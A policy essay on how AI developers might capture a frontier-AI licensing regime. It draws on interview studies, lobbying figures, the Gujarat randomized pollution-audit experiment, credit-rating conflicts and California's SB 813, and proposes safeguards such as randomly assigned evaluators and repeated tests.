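A company can influence a licensing body's decisions without having a vote on it. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says make capture more likely: fast technical change, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies.

Suppose a licensing agency is deciding whether to test models for their ability to copy themselves to other computers. A developer could withhold the results of an early test that went badly. An official who hopes to work for the developer next year might not ask for them, and a university group that relies on the developer's computing credits might avoid the subject. The developer could also have spent years persuading officials that safety mainly means stopping offensive answers, so that nobody thinks to test for self-copying. If the agency persisted,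 lobbyists could ask Congress to cut its budget. The lobbying might appear in public disclosures, but the other influences would leave little trace.

### What AI policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) reports on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with current or former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, campaign groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

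| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of engineers and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changes policy. But agenda-setting still belongs at the top, because it works before there is a decision for anyone to scrutinise. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than legislators do. In a licensing system, companies could argue for months about the pass mark on a test while nobody asked whether it was the right test.

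Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition. One of those three thought developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not managed to commercialise their products. Leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year, so that reason no longer applies.

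Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in news articles about large AI events. The most common involved shaping the public narrative, or breaking laws and stretching their meaning. Wei and colleagues speak of capture only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, while Birhane and colleagues counted the methods of influence. News coverage of conferences would also tend to mention speeches more often than job offers.

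Groups other than AI developers also have an interest in licensing decisions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that lawyers, health care providers, schools and media companies might press a central regulator to protect them from AI. Under that pressure, a licensor could refuse a safe model because it would undercut what lawyers charge to draft contracts. Safeguards against capture therefore need to cover both the applicant and anyone who stands to gain from a refusal.

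### Lobbying and job moves since 2024

Spending has risen since those interviews. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

Much more money goes into campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The two groups want different laws, so the effects of their spending may partly cancel out, but both are helping to choose the politicians who would appoint a licensor and set its budget.

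People have also moved between government and industry in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon after. The White House recruited Michael Kratsios from the AI company Scale AI to direct its science policy office, and Sriram Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz to advise on AI.

None of these moves shows that anyone did a company a favour. A waiting period before officials can join a company they have judged would still be a sensible precaution, and less wasteful than refusing to hire from industry. It could last two years for staff who tested a particular developer's models, and the government could pay part of their salary if they could not find other suitable work.

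### The Gujarat experiment

The most direct evidence on how to keep assessors honest comes from factories in western India. In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit, in which an auditor visited three times and sent pollution readings to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

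But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. For so low a fee, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test another arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this type of audit. For 2009 and 2010 they randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

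1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

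Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. For 73% of plants, auditors had reported a reading just below the limit, which would look believable without causing trouble. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the result.

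Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

The board's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. An AI developer would be in the same position if the licensor kept approving models that narrowly failed their tests.

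Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise them. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant.

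Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor plants could choose them. The research funder 3ie attributes part of the reform's success to local conditions, including court supervision and broad agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system had failed. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

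### What would carry over to AI testing

The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for the most serious dangers. Random assignment would still help. If one of four qualified evaluators were lenient, a developer that could choose would pick it every time, but under random assignment would get it only a quarter of the time. If the licensor assigned two evaluators to each model, at least one would be strict. The evaluators would need to work separately, because Laffont and Martimort's argument for dividing regulators depends on each having its own information.

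Some evaluators specialise in biology and others in hacking, so the licensor would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of test. It should also exclude any evaluator that had recently worked for the developer or a close competitor. With so few evaluators, these exclusions could leave only one name on a list, and the developer would then know who would run the test. Paying to train new evaluators may therefore do more for independence than a stricter conflict-of-interest rule.

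Access is a harder problem because an AI evaluator needs the developer to provide the model, remove some of its safeguards and supply computing power, whereas a factory auditor can simply take a sample from the outlet pipe. A developer could obstruct an evaluator that reported bad results, even if it had no say in choosing the evaluator. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), address part of this. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, get reasonable answers to their questions, and be largely free to publish concerns about how the developer treated them. A licensing law could also count any test the developer obstructs as a failure.

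Repeating a test is also less conclusive for AI than for smoke. If a second team finds a jailbreak that the first missed, the first may have been dishonest, careless or unlucky. The licensor could tell these apart more easily by occasionally giving evaluators a model with a planted weakness that any competent team should find, and could base accuracy bonuses on whether they find it.

Suppose an evaluator gains $2 million by pleasing a developer with a false pass. If the licensor repeats the tests on 20% of models, and repeating them exposes a false pass half the time, a false pass has a 10% chance of being exposed. The penalty would then have to exceed $20 million to deter it, which could be more than a small evaluator owns. If the licensor repeated the tests on every model, the chance of exposure would rise to 50%, and a penalty of just over $4 million would be enough. Gujarat had too many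 plants to recheck them all, but a licensor of frontier models might be able to retest every one.

Evaluators must not know in advance which tests the licensor will repeat. The US body that inspects company auditors had this problem with the accounting firm KPMG, which admitted in 2019 that senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection and had revised some of the work beforehand. Some of the information came from an employee KPMG had hired from the inspection body. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty.

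### Credit ratings and the auditors AI companies must hire

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once earned their money mainly from investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In 2012 John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from that period. Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once both charged them.

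The consequences were much worse in the 2000s, when banks were selling securities made from home loans. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. Bad forecasts of house prices were partly to blame, but Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

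A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay rating agencies in advance, so that issuers could not withhold the fee after a poor rating. They could still go to a different agency the next year. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to some securities, much as Gujarat later assigned its auditors. The final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the system.

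The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord are about to create the same conflict, because each has promised to hire its own outside auditor by the end of December. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to examine only the controls that work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would probably gain from a rule limiting them to accredited firms, but anyone can check the accord for these omissions.

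Investors could at least compare a credit rating with what later happened to the bond. The accord's auditors report to the companies' own boards, so outsiders may never learn what the auditors concluded. Publishing each auditor's scope, fee, main findings and other business with the developer would make a lenient auditor easier to identify.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments require AI companies to buy the services of a private regulator. The regulators, which could be businesses or non-profit organisations, would compete for customers. Governments would authorise them to impose requirements on those customers and collect fines.

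Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would produce better and cheaper ways to supervise AI than a government agency could invent. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains how they meant to avoid a race to the bottom. Governments set the outcomes that private regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate, and license only regulators that can show they achieve them. The regulators can then compete on price and method but not on how well they protect the public.

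This depends on whether the government can measure the outcomes. It probably can for minor accidents that happen every week, but for catastrophes it would have to wait too long. Suppose a strict regulator's models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and a lenient regulator's models each have a 1% chance. If each regulator supervises ten models for five years, there is a 95% chance of no disaster under the strict one and a 61% chance under the lenient one. The government would most likely see no disasters under either regulator, and the lenient one would be cheaper for developers.

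In 2023 Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market of private regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies. They found that governments could easily choose the wrong incentives. If regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust to how closely they are being watched, and the regulators lose their reason to improve. Bova and his co-authors recommended paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

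A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this could work better. Suppose careful testing catches 80% of unsafe models, careless testing catches 20%, and careful testing costs an extra 2 per model. If regulators receive 10 for each catch and half of all models are unsafe, careful testing earns them an extra 3 per model, which is more than the added cost. If only one model in ten is unsafe, it earns them an extra 0.6, which is less than the added cost, so they stop testing carefully just as the system seems to be succeeding.

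Suppose the government pays regulators steadily, so that a licence to regulate is worth 100, and withdraws the licence after a serious miss. If the government discovers half of all misses, careful testing saves a regulator an average of 3 per model even when only one model in ten is unsafe, which is still enough to cover the cost of testing. If unsafe models became much rarer, the incentive to test carefully would fade here too, and the government would have to plant some faulty ones.

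### California's SB 813

California considered a version of this idea and then dropped most of it. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have had immunity from some lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a milder version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

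Either version would have given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, since a lenient certificate would have protected them in court just as well as a strict one. The attorney general was to set minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules, so the quality of certification would have depended heavily on that office's ability to judge the certifiers. A stronger design might give developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers by removing legal protection from every customer of a certifier that lost its authorisation for negligence.

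By July 2026 the bill had replaced that plan with a state commission that would write safety standards. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, sponsored the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September dropped the commission and the presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Developers do not have to hire one, and an audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

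The law lets a developer pay its assessor at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The developer could still hire a different assessor next time, as the plants in Gujarat did, or avoid commissioning a report if it expected a bad one. Assessors must, however, report changes in their sources of funding every year, which would help officials notice if an assessor was becoming too dependent on one developer.

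If the state later made these assessments compulsory, it could turn this recognition into accreditation for a licensing system and assign the assessors itself. It would also need to look at who helps write the criteria, since the law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies may expose each other's attempts to get a favourable rule, but they all have an interest in cheaper tests.

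### When competition raises standards

Competition between assessors tends to lower standards when the company being assessed chooses the assessor and mainly wants a pass. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. In New York State, where drivers choose among private garages for car emissions tests, Victor Bennett and three colleagues found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often.

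Assessments can be better when the customer suffers from a bad one. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in Chicago in the 1890s with support from fire insurers, who lost money when a faulty product burned down a building. An insurer that covered damage from AI accidents would have a similar reason to want a strict evaluator. But no insurer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so its financial interest in preventing one would be limited to the amount it had agreed to cover.

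Concern for their reputation may make auditors a little more accurate even when the companies they audit choose them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more in Gujarat's ordinary audit market, although false reporting was still widespread. An AI licensor could let evaluators compete to develop better tests and win public research money, but assign evaluators to developers itself. Evaluators would then have a reason to improve without having to please the companies they judge.

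### Safeguards and the signs that they are failing

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding and stronger ethics rules. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency alone would help much, and many thought there was little anyone could do about officials' admiration for successful engineers. A licensor would therefore need several safeguards and a way to notice when one had stopped working. Many of the warning signs of capture in the table could have innocent explanations, so they are only reasons to investigate.

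| Safeguard | Channel it blocks | Sign that it is failing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensor assigns accredited evaluators at random | Funding, through the choice of a lenient assessor | Developers often get an assignment changed | Evaluators spend time learning unfamiliar systems |
| Developers pay a compulsory levy into a common fund | Funding | Developers negotiate the fund's budget | A new law, and a charge on every developer covered |
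| The licensor secretly repeats tests and plants faulty models | Control of information | Repeat tests never contradict the first result | Paying for tests twice, and more copies of the model to protect |
| Evaluators have a legal right to models, records and staff | Control of information | Reports often mention missing data or late access | A greater risk that someone leaks secrets or steals the model |
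| Officials wait two years before joining a company they judged | Jobs | Waivers become routine | Harder recruitment, and pay during the wait |
| The licensor employs its own testers at competitive salaries | Control of information and agenda-setting | Decisions repeat the developer's figures, or posts stay empty | Salaries well above normal government pay |
| Independent experts and public-interest groups receive money to propose tests | Agenda-setting | Required tests match those that developers already run | Grants, and more time to agree on tests |
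| Officials publish their meetings and the changes made to draft rules | Lobbying | A rule changes with no recorded request or reason | Staff time, and less candid conversations |
| The state withdraws accreditation from evaluators with serious conflicts | Funding and jobs | No evaluator ever loses accreditation, even after serious misses | Fewer evaluators in a field that already has too few |
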